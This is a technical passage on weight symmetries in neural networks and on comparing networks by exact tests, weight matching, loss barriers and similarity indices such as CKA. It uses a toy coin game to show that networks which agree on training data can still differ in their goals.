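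The residual stream has a symmetry of its own. Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step called RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The gains give each coordinate a special role, which seems to rule out rotating the stream. But, as Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, explain, you can absorb the gains into whichever weight matrix W comes next, by replacing W with Diag(γ)W, where γ is the list of gains. What remains of the normalisation depends only on the vector's length, and rotations preserve length. For any rotation or reflection G,

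RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x) G.

You can therefore multiply everything that enters the stream by G, as long as every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation. G has to be the same in all layers because each layer adds its update to the same running total. You can also scale the whole stream by a positive number, because the normalisation removes the scale. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. For these models, you first adjust the weights so that everything written to the stream has an average of zero, which reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

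Two smaller symmetries complete the usual list. Many models have gated feed-forward layers, which compute two sets of hidden values and multiply them unit by unit. Only one set passes through an activation function, so you can multiply any value in the other set by a nonzero number and divide the corresponding readouts by it. The second symmetry comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores for next tokens into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that you can add the same vector to the weights of every output, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

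Which of these symmetries matter depends on where in the transformer one looks. Yao and colleagues point out that the query-key changes alter the query and key vectors but not the residual stream. The angle between two query vectors therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of M, even with rotary encoding.

### An exact test for one hidden layer

A list of symmetries does not by itself tell you whether one of them, or a long series of them, connects two given networks. For one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues found a test that settles this without a search. For ReLU, it starts from the identity

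ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

Each unit thus contributes a bend, from |z|, and a linear part, from z. The bend lies where the unit's input w · x + b is zero, which is a line when there are two inputs and a hyperplane in general. Bends along the same hyperplane can reinforce or cancel one another, whichever side of it each unit is active on.

The test has two parts:

- For each line, take every unit that bends there, multiply its readout by the length of the vector (w, b), and add up the results. This is the aggregate rescaled readout. Multiplying by the length makes the total immune to scaling, because α in the weights cancels 1/α in the readout.
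- Add up the linear parts of all the units, ½ Σ a_j (w_j · x + b_j), together with the contributions of any constant units. This is the linear residual.

Theiss and colleagues prove that symmetries from their catalogue connect two networks if and only if the networks have the same aggregate rescaled readout for every line and the same linear residual. The networks may have different numbers of units.

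One direction of the proof shows that no symmetry in the catalogue changes either quantity. The other direction uses symmetries from the catalogue to turn the first network into the second. It combines the second network's units with copies of the first network's units, with the signs of the copies' readouts flipped. If the two networks pass the test, this combination computes zero, and its units can be sorted into groups that the catalogue allows to be added. After all these groups are added to the first network, each original unit has a copy that cancels it, and removing these pairs leaves exactly the second network.

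In example network A, the unit ReLU(c) has the vector (1, 0, 0), with length 1, and ReLU(c − 1) has the vector (1, 0, −1), with length √2. Both units have readout 1. In B, the vector for ReLU(2c) has length 2 and the readout is ½, so their product is 1, as it is for ReLU(c) in A. The third unit of D bends along the line c = 1 and its vector has length 10√2, but it contributes nothing because its readout is 0.

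| Network | Line c = 0 | Line c = 1 | Line e = 0 | Line e = 1 | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | √2 | 0 | 0 | c − ½ |
| B | 1 | √2 | 0 | 0 | c − ½ |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | √2 | e − ½ |
| D | 1 | √2 | 0 | 0 | c − ½ |

A, B and D have identical rows, and C differs from them in every column. The test classifies all three pairs correctly using only the weights, so nobody has to choose probe inputs or suspect in advance that the coin and the end of the level might be in different places.

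If two ReLU networks with one hidden layer fail the test, they compute different functions, even if the catalogue is incomplete. Bends along other lines or a linear function cannot reproduce a bend along a given line, so networks with different entries in the table must have different outputs somewhere. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks (2026)* credits Ramakrishnan, among others, with a complete classification for this case. Apart from permutation and scaling, the only symmetries arise in special cases where some of the units combine into a linear function. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report that permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries under known conditions.

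The test is also very strict. Suppose retraining shifts one of A's units from ReLU(c − 1) to ReLU(c − 1.001). The bend moves to a new line, so the entry for c = 1 drops from √2 to 0, although the output changes by at most 0.001. Almost any retrained network would fail the test this way. A useful version would need to measure how far apart two sets of bends are and set a tolerance for the difference.

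The test also compares functions rather than goals. A network that doubles all of A's scores makes the same choices as A, but it fails the test because its readouts and residual are twice A's. This false alarm is easy to fix by checking whether one row of the table is a positive multiple of the other. Other changes that preserve a goal, such as potential shaping, don't produce such a simple pattern.

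### Why depth makes the problem harder

Applying the test separately to each layer of a deeper network doesn't work. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(−h − 1), where h is the activation of a ReLU unit in the first. Because h is never negative, the second unit is never active, and changing its bias from −1 to −2 doesn't change the network's function. A test of the second layer alone would treat h as an input that could take any value, and would wrongly distinguish the two networks. Theiss and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue covers only symmetries within a layer, not those between layers.

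*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* describes the general problem for more than one hidden layer as unsolved, but there are partial answers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic (2026)* treats non-degenerate networks that have whole-number weights and biases and map inputs between 0 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1. It translates each network into a formula in a logic with degrees of truth. Two networks compute the same function if the rules of the logic can turn one formula into the other, and some of the rewriting steps correspond to symmetries that span several layers. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters (2026)*, deep networks whose activation functions are polynomials of high enough degree have only permutation and scaling symmetries, except for unusual weights. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments by Grigsby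 and others in which deeper ReLU networks were more likely to have hidden symmetries and wider ones were less likely to.

Mathematicians have complete lists of the weight changes that leave a single attention layer's function unchanged, but not of those for a whole transformer. Tran and colleagues say they know of no complete list across the layers of any deep model.

Even a complete list of these changes would not make the comparison easy. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks (2025)* examines how hard it is to decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the networks' size. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. If two networks compute different functions, there is always a short proof,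 which identifies a region of inputs on which their outputs differ. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time.

This result concerns the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training may be easier. When a known symmetry connects two networks, the right permutations and matrices are a proof of sameness that anyone can check by applying them to one network and comparing the weights with the other's. Finding them is the difficult part, and it is the task of weight-matching algorithms.

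### Changes that only the training data allow

All the symmetries so far hold on every input. Zhao and colleagues also define weaker ones, including data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the output only on particular data, and distribution symmetries, which preserve only an average over the data distribution. Under a distribution symmetry, individual outputs can change as long as the changes cancel in the average. Neither kind is guaranteed to hold on data from another distribution.

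A weight change that preserves a network's output on all inputs only re-encodes its goal, but one that preserves the output only on the training data can replace that goal. Swapping the two inputs of network A, which turns it into network C, preserves the output only on the training data.

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom of both sorts training leaves in a simple case, a two-layer linear network. Such a network has no activation function and computes W₂W₁x. They divide the directions in which an input can vary into three groups:

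- Relevant directions vary in the training data and affect the correct output.
- Irrelevant directions vary in the training data but have no bearing on the correct output.
- Unobserved directions do not occur in the training data at all.

Every solution that fits the training data as well as possible has a first layer of the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁P_i + Γ₂P_u.

The first term handles the relevant directions. S and V come from the data, while Q can be any matrix that preserves all the relevant information, because the second layer can undo it. Choosing a different Q re-encodes this information. P_i picks out the irrelevant part of an input and P_u the unobserved part. The second layer has to cancel whatever Γ₁ lets through from the irrelevant directions, which limits Γ₁ slightly. Γ₂ can be any matrix, since no training input has an unobserved part for it to act on.

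A linear version of the coin game has one hidden unit with a readout of 1, so its score is w_c · c + w_e · e. In training, c always equals e, and the correct score is their shared value. The only observed input direction is therefore (1, 1), and the only unobserved one is (1, −1). Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the solutions (w_c, w_e) are (½, ½) + t(1, −1) for every number t.

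| t | Weights on c and e | Score when c = 2, e = 0 | Score when c = 0, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 |
| −½ | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| −1½ | (−1, 2) | −2 | 4 |

Three agents are indistinguishable in training but have different goals. The agent in the top row pursues the coin, and the one in the third row pursues the end of the level. The one in the bottom row avoids the coin, even when that means less progress towards the end.

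Developers often penalise large weights during training, which reduces this freedom. Braun and colleagues show that the solutions with the smallest weights put no weight on unobserved directions, so the penalty selects a single solution, here t = 0. An agent with t = 0 is indifferent between the coin and the end of the level, so it doesn't have the intended goal.

The first layers of A and C split in the same way. A's weights (1, 0) are (½, ½) + (½, −½), and C's weights (0, 1) are (½, ½) − (½, −½), so they differ only in the unobserved direction. Replacing c with (1 − s)c + se in every unit of A gives a continuous family of networks that runs from A at s = 0 to C at s = 1. The training outputs are 0, 1 and 3 for every s in this range. On the distinguishing input c = 2, e = 0, the output falls from 3 at s = 0 to 1 at s = ½ and 0 at s = 1. Only A itself belongs to A's symmetry orbit, because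 any positive s tilts the lines along which the function bends.

ReLU networks have another freedom that the linear formula doesn't capture. Adding a unit ReLU(c − 2) with a readout of −100 to A leaves the training outputs unchanged, because the unit is inactive when c is 0, 1 or 2. But a move with c = 3, which A would have scored at 5, now gets −95, so the agent avoids the moves that bring it closest to the coin. The difference appears at a larger value of c than training contained and involves no new direction. The exact test detects this change because the function now bends along c = 2.

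The same problem occurs at every layer of larger models, where the inputs are the previous layer's activations. Maurya and colleagues encountered it when they combined several transformers by matching what each component did on a small sample of data. Many sets of weights reproduced the behaviour on the sample but acted differently on activations outside it. They added a penalty for moving away from the original weights, which determines which weights are chosen but cannot guarantee the behaviour outside the sample.

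Someone who has the training data can at least compute the unobserved directions for the first layer and check whether two networks differ there. In practice, the boundary between observed and unobserved directions is less sharp than in the coin game. If the coin and the end of the level were in different places in a few training levels, the direction (1, −1) would count as observed, and only t = ½ would fit perfectly. But training would move the weights only weakly towards that value, because few examples would depend on it, and training could end with much of the wrong goal still in the weights.

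## Matching weights and interpolating between networks

Researchers align two networks by choosing the symmetry that brings one set of weights as close as possible to the other. Separately trained networks never match exactly, so researchers also need to judge whether the remaining difference matters. They usually do this by averaging the two networks' aligned weights and checking whether the resulting network still works.

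### Pairing up the hidden units

To align a layer of n hidden units by permutation, you pair each unit of one network with a different unit of the other. There are n! possible pairings, too many to try one by one. But if each possible pair has a similarity score and the goal is to maximize the total, this is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs. The Hungarian algorithm solves such problems exactly in time roughly proportional to n³.

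The score for a pair of units can come from activations or from weights. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and scores a pair by how similarly the two units respond, for example by the correlation between their activations. Weight matching needs no inputs and instead multiplies each weight of one unit, including biases and readouts, by the corresponding weight of the other, then adds up the products. The pairing with the highest total also has the smallest squared distance between the two sets of weights.

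Networks A and B show both scores at work. The correlations in the table are over the three training inputs.

| Unit of A | Correlation with B's ReLU(c − 1) | Correlation with B's ReLU(2c) | Weight score with B's ReLU(c − 1) | Weight score with B's ReLU(2c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(c) | 0.87 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ReLU(c − 1) | 1 | 0.87 | 3 | 2.5 |

Pairing the units in their existing order gives a total of 1.73 for activations and 4.5 for weights. Swapping them raises the totals to 2 and 5.5, so both methods undo B's reordering. For A and C, activation matching keeps the existing order and gives perfect correlations, because the two networks have identical activations throughout training.

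In deeper networks, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Theus and colleagues note that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Weight matching therefore aligns one layer at a time, holding the others fixed and solving the assignment problem for that layer using both its incoming and outgoing weights. It cycles through the layers until nothing changes. The total never falls, but the process can stop at an alignment that is not the best one. Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa introduced this procedure in *Git Re-Basin* (2022).

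### The loss barrier

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly a network's outputs fit the data. Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ. The loss barrier between networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of: L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)].

The first term is the loss of a mixture of the two networks, and the bracket is what the loss would be if it changed linearly from one endpoint to the other. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

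Researchers take a low barrier as a sign of sameness because averaging two networks' weights usually harms performance. A network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, so averaging the weights does not average the networks' functions. If the averaged network still performs well, the paired units probably do similar jobs in both networks. If one network is a re-encoding of the other and the alignment has removed every difference of form, their weights are identical and the barrier is exactly zero. But a comparison method has to infer sameness from a low barrier, and this reverse inference is much less secure.

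In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if networks are wide enough, a permutation can almost always make the barrier between two trained solutions low. *Git Re-Basin* supported this with experiments, but only for very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method needed 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16, both standard image classifiers. If the conjecture is true, barriers are less useful for comparing goals, because nearly all solutions to a training task would be connected and a low barrier would be weak evidence of which one a network has found.

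### Barriers in the example

For the four small networks, let the loss be the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct scores of 0, 1 and 3. All four have zero training loss, so the barrier is the highest loss along the line. In every row with a barrier, the loss peaks at the midpoint.

| Pair | Alignment | Midpoint network | Its training outputs | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
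| A and B | None | ReLU(c − ½) + ¾ · ReLU(1½c − ½) | 0, 1.25, 3.375 | 0.068 |
| A and B | Permutation | ¾ · ReLU(1½c) + ReLU(c − 1) | 0, 1.125, 3.25 | 0.026 |
| A and B | Permutation and scaling | Same as A | 0, 1, 3 | 0 |
| A and D | Permutation, after adding an empty unit to A | Same function as A | 0, 1, 3 | 0 |
| A and C | None needed | ReLU((c + e)/2) + ReLU((c + e)/2 − 1) | 0, 1, 3 | 0 |

When matching allows only permutations, the barrier wrongly indicates that B represents a different function. The barrier is small only because B's scaling factor is small. If B had multiplied the incoming weight by 9 and divided the readout by 9, the barrier would be about 5.3, higher than the loss of 3.3 for a network that always outputs zero. Larger factors raise the barrier without limit, although the function stays the same.

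In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue that scaling can be ignored because ordinary training rarely produces networks with rescaled units like B's. A penalty on large weights tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and would turn B's rescaled unit back into A's. Their argument is reasonable for two networks fresh from the same training procedure, but it doesn't cover a network that another party has since compressed or deliberately rewritten. Someone checking such a network should remove the scaling first.

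Scaling can be removed, but there is no similar fix for the test's failure to distinguish C from A. The networks on the line from A to C are the ones described earlier that all fit the training data, yet their output for c = 2, e = 0 falls from 3 at A to 1 at the midpoint and 0 at C. Measuring the barrier on that input still gives zero. If the correct score is 3, the squared errors are 0 for A, 4 for the midpoint and 9 for C. The midpoint's error is below the 4.5 expected from the endpoints, and the error is likewise below the expected value everywhere else between A and C. The difference shows only in the losses of A and C themselves, which can be compared without interpolating.

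### Aligning transformers

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to more of the symmetries of transformers. To pair attention heads, they compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on the arbitrary choice of basis inside each head. For the residual stream, they use an exact formula to compute the rotation that brings one network's weights closest to the other's.

They then refine the result with learned matching, which treats the alignment itself as something to train:

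1. Apply the current permutations and rotation to the second network.
2. Mix the two networks, with λ chosen at random between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Compute the mixture's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Adjust the permutations and rotation to reduce that loss, and repeat.

A permutation cannot change gradually, so the method stores a table of real numbers for each permutation and rounds the table to the nearest permutation whenever it mixes the networks.

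Theus and colleagues tested this on small vision transformers, which classify images, and on a six-layer version of the language model GPT-2. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Alignment | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
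| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the loss barrier between these networks therefore came from weight differences that symmetries can account for. Learned matching barely changed the permutations of heads and feed-forward units, and its gains came mainly from small corrections to the rotation.

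In June 2026, Li and Shen scaled the approach up with dual learned matching, which transforms both networks instead of fitting one to the other. They also trained the matrices inside the attention heads. They proved that transforming one network can achieve anything that transforming both can, so the benefit must come from easier training. Most of their language models were Pythia models, which come in same-size pairs, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. They measured the barriers on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

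| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HuggingFace test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone barely helped at this scale. It reduced the barrier only to 6.04 for the 160-million-parameter pair and slightly raised it, to 4.75, for the billion-parameter pair. The near-zero barriers depend on training the alignment.

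### What a trained alignment proves

The transformations preserve each network's function exactly, so training them cannot hide a difference between the two endpoints and can only change the behavior of the mixtures in between. But the transformations have many adjustable parameters. For the billion-parameter Pythia models, the value and output matrices alone give each network about 8.4 million, and rotating the residual stream adds about 2.1 million. Li and Shen adjust all of these to reduce the loss on WikiText, then measure the barrier on held-out WikiText articles.

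Their results suggest that this training fits the mixtures to the style of WikiText as well as undoing symmetries. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The two billion-parameter models score 17.69 and 17.64. After alignment, a mixture of nine tenths of one model and one tenth of the other scores about 13, better than either model, whereas the unaligned mixture scores about 24. Averaging can cancel some of the two models' separate errors, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gain from adding only a tenth of the second model.

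On other tasks, the merged models do much worse than the originals. On an easy set of school science questions, an original billion-parameter model answers 56.7% correctly, the merged model answers 37.2%, and a model merged without alignment answers 29.1%. On a second set of science questions, accuracy falls from 83.9% to 64.4% after merging. Li and Shen acknowledge the problem and suggest that more alignment training might reduce it. For now, a low barrier on one kind of text doesn't guarantee that the merged model will work on another, so it is weak evidence that the two original models would behave alike under distribution shift.

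A trained alignment would be stronger evidence if the same procedure failed on networks known to differ. The pairs in both studies learned the same task, so we can't tell from the results how often the procedure would connect networks with different goals. It would certainly connect A and C, which have no barrier between them even before alignment.

### Wide networks that need no alignment

In October 2025, Ito and colleagues showed that a low barrier doesn't always require matching units. They trained pairs of image classifiers at many times the usual width and averaged them without permuting their units. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, averaging lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points without weight matching and by 7.0 with it. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the drops were 2.7 and 5.1 points. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also did no harm. The loss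 barrier nearly vanished once the researchers multiplied the averaged network's outputs by a suitable constant.

Ito and colleagues' explanation is that a very wide network trained with a strong penalty on large weights uses only a small share of its units, and two such networks mostly use different ones. Each network's weights therefore map the other's activations to nearly zero. The averaged network contains both originals side by side, and its output is close to a scaled-down sum of their outputs. When they weakened the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned.

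The same thing can happen with A and C. Suppose each network has four hidden units, with A's two working units in the first two places, C's in the last two, and zero weights everywhere else. Averaging the networks halves every weight and readout, so the midpoint network computes (A + C)/4. Doubling its output, which does not affect the choice of move, gives the average of A and C. That average is 0, 1 and 3 on the training inputs and 1.5 on the distinguishing input.

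Any two networks of this kind that agree in training would pass the test, however different their internal workings or goals. A low barrier between very wide networks may therefore show only that both fit the data. Ito and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simple image datasets, and it generally requires even wider networks than permutation-based averaging does, so it probably doesn't explain the results for transformers.

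### Text classifiers with different strategies

Despite these problems, barriers may track how real networks generalise. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

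A classifier can do well on this task by checking whether both sentences contain the same words. But "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic test HANS is designed to catch such shortcuts, and the researchers used a part of it in which relying on word overlap always gives the wrong answer.

For each pair of classifiers, they measured the loss at eleven points along the line between them, using ordinary examples from the original task. They calculated the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on that line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.45, falls to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, but the convexity gap is 0.15 because the loss rises by 0.15 between the two dips.

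Grouping the classifiers by this measure produced clusters of 88 and 12. Their average accuracy on the original task was nearly the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%, but on the diagnostic examples the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The barriers therefore distinguished classifiers that behave differently under distribution shift, although no shifted examples were used to measure them. Convexity gaps measured only on the training data also predicted this difference.

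This is the best evidence that barriers can detect what ordinary accuracy conceals, but it has limits:

- Within the larger cluster, diagnostic accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so two well-connected classifiers could still behave quite differently. Most of this cluster's answers were also wrong.
- The ordinary barrier was a weaker guide than the convexity gap. Clustering based on it had a correlation of only −0.49 with diagnostic accuracy.
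- In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the two clusters scored 43.6 and 42.4 on the diagnostic test, and ordinary test scores separated them more clearly than diagnostic scores did.
- In a third task, judging grammar, a single classifier out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps.
- RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters.

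Juneja and colleagues checked whether permutation could explain the barriers. They applied the methods from *Git Re-Basin* and found that the units were already in the best order, as expected for networks with a common starting point. They did not remove the other symmetries of attention heads.

They also found that the plain distance between two classifiers' weights predicted diagnostic accuracy very well. Distance also does better than the barrier in the example, where it is 0 between A and B and 2 between A and C once permutation and scaling are removed. But distance is informative for the BERT classifiers because they share a starting point. Networks trained from different starting points are far apart even when they behave alike.

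### Image classifiers with different cues

To control what their networks relied on, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position depending on the class, so that a classifier could use either the object or the box's position. They tested the networks on several versions of the images, including some with no box, some with the box in a random place, and some with the box in the position for a different class. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' loss unaffected.

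The straight line between a network trained with the boxes and one trained without them had a loss barrier, even after activation matching. A curved path usually had no barrier, but the networks along it responded differently to the altered images. A curved path of low loss almost always exists between two large networks, so only the straight line is informative.

A second experiment resembles a developer training an existing system further. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. With small or medium training steps, the new network usually stayed connected to the old one and still relied on the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. A barrier also appeared if every original training image had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing about the objects and had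 to start from scratch. In all these cases, the barrier correctly indicated whether the network's way of classifying had changed.

The researchers then used barriers to change a network deliberately. Their method fine-tunes the network on 2,500 clean images while pushing it away from any weights that a low-loss straight line connects to the original. Another loss term pulls together the network's average representations of each class with and without the box. In one test, 60% of the original training images had boxes. When the box was in a random place, the network was 17.5% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning with small steps and 73.4% accurate after the new method.

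Without the additional term, fine-tuning with the barrier term sometimes taught the network to go against the cue. In one dataset, where the cue was a picture of a piece of clothing attached to each photograph, a network fine-tuned this way classified 66% of plain photographs correctly but only 21% of those with the usual clothing attached. A barrier can therefore show that a network has changed without showing whether it has improved.

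Lubana and colleagues conjecture from these results that if two trained networks have no low-loss straight line between them, after allowing for symmetries, they are mechanistically dissimilar. If this is true, treating the lack of such a line as a sign of dissimilarity would produce no false alarms, but it could still miss dissimilar networks that are connected.

Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer concerns this other direction. It states that two networks cannot be connected if they rely on features of different complexity, where a feature's complexity is the number of straight-line pieces needed to separate the classes using it. They argue that zero loss along the whole line requires each pair of matched units to be active on the same training inputs. Features of different complexity activate units on different shares of the inputs, so no permutation can match the units.

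The theorem doesn't cover different features of equal complexity, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that networks that rely on such features could be connected. That is the case with A and C, whose matched units are active on the same training inputs.

The paper argues that this is unlikely in practice, because a network trained on data with several equally simple features learns to use all of them. In the linear coin game, that corresponds to equal weights on c and e, which a penalty on large weights also selects. But earlier training can lead to a different solution. A network that has already learned to score moves by the coin alone makes no errors on levels where the coin is always at the end, so without the penalty, further training doesn't change it. The same is true of a network that has learned to score moves by the end of the level, and there is no barrier between the two.

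## Similarity indices and what they ignore

Similarity indices, unlike weight matching, don't require two networks of the same design or a search for the best alignment. An index compares one layer's activations from each network on the same probe inputs and produces a single number, even if the layers differ in width. Re-encoding the same values changes activations as well as weights, so an index has to ignore some differences, and different indices ignore different ones.

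### The main indices

Let X and Y be the two networks' activation matrices for n probe inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Most indices first centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average from its entries. We write ‖X‖² for the sum of X's squared entries.

The representational similarity matrix is K = XXᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of the activation vectors for two inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them. K is n × n regardless of the layer's width, so one can compare it directly with the matrix L = YYᵀ from another network. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates the entries above the diagonal of K with those of L.

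CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares the same two matrices after centring. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices if you write each out as one long vector.

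Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares units instead of pairs of inputs. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has as many correlations as the narrower layer has units. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations. A variant called SVCCA first discards minor directions of variation, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the first network's activations.

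Linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's and reports the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

The Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, so it is 0 when some Q maps X exactly onto Y. Correlation matching pairs the two networks' units one to one, like the activation matching used to align weights, and averages the correlations of the pairs.

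| Index | Reordering units | Rotating the activations | Scaling all units by one factor | Scaling units by different factors | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| SVCCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Counts, unless the retained directions stay the same |
| Linear regression | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores only in the predicting network | Ignores only in the predicting network |
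| Correlation of similarity matrices | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Counts |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Counts |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Correlation matching | Ignores | Counts | Ignores | Ignores | Counts |

As Klabunde and colleagues put it, an index should ignore exactly those transformations under which two representations count as equivalent. Choosing an index therefore means deciding which differences don't matter. An index can err by ignoring too few transformations, so that equivalent representations look different, or by ignoring too many, so that it misses real differences.

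One way to choose a similarity index is to match the changes it ignores to the symmetries of the layer. The residual stream of a transformer keeps its function under rotations and overall scaling, and CKA ignores both. Query and key vectors without rotary encoding can undergo any invertible linear map, so CCA suits them because it ignores such maps. CKA fits ReLU layers less well because it treats the separate rescaling of units as a difference, although this is a symmetry of the layer, and ignores rotations, which generally are not. Correlation matching fits better, and Klabunde and colleagues describe versions of CKA and Procrustes designed for ReLU layers.

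If CKA also ignored separate rescaling of each coordinate, it would ignore every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate, followed by another rotation or reflection, and CKA already ignores rotations and reflections. Kornblith and colleagues prove that an index that ignores every invertible linear map is useless when the layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, because it then gives the same score to all representations of full rank.

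"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that the relative size of activations carries information. Networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, and gradient descent learns faster along those directions. In a test of matching corresponding layers across ten networks of the same design, linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time and mean CCA 1.4%. This supports using CKA to compare networks trained in the ordinary way, but it doesn't show that large activations matter to a network's output.

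### Scores for the four networks

On the three training inputs, the centred columns of A are (−1, 0, 1) for ReLU(c) and (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔) for ReLU(c − 1). The dot products of these columns with themselves and each other make up XᵀX, whose entries are 2, 1, 1 and ⅔. The squares of these entries add up to 6.44.

B has A's columns in the opposite order, with the column for ReLU(c) doubled. The entries of its YᵀY are ⅔, 2, 2 and 8, and their squares add up to 72.44. The dot products between A's columns and B's are 1, 4, ⅔ and 2, and their squares add up to 21.44. So CKA is 21.44/√(6.44 × 72.44), or about 0.99. The calculation is the same for the other pairs.

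| Pair | ‖YᵀX‖² | ‖XᵀX‖² | ‖YᵀY‖² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 21.44 | 6.44 | 72.44 | 0.99 |
| A and D | 117.56 | 6.44 | 4,673.11 | 0.68 |
| A and C | 6.44 | 6.44 | 6.44 | 1 |

The network with the changed goal (C) scores higher than either harmless re-encoding (B or D), so any threshold that accepts B or D also accepts C.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains. D scores so low because its third unit, which contributes nothing to the output, accounts for 96% of the variance in its hidden layer.

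The other indices fail in different ways:

| Index | A and B | A and D | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression, in either direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of similarity matrices, without centring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after centring | 1.34 | 7.03 | 0 |

Every index treats A and C as identical, because their activations on these inputs are.

The perfect scores that CCA and regression give B and D are not evidence that either method handles them correctly. Three centred inputs leave only two independent directions, and A's two units fill both. Any network whose hidden layer also fills both would score 1 against A, even if it gave different outputs in training. With more probe inputs, CCA would still give D a perfect score, because it computes only as many correlations as the narrower layer has units, and A's two units have exact counterparts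 in D. If both networks had useless units of different kinds, the average correlation would fall.

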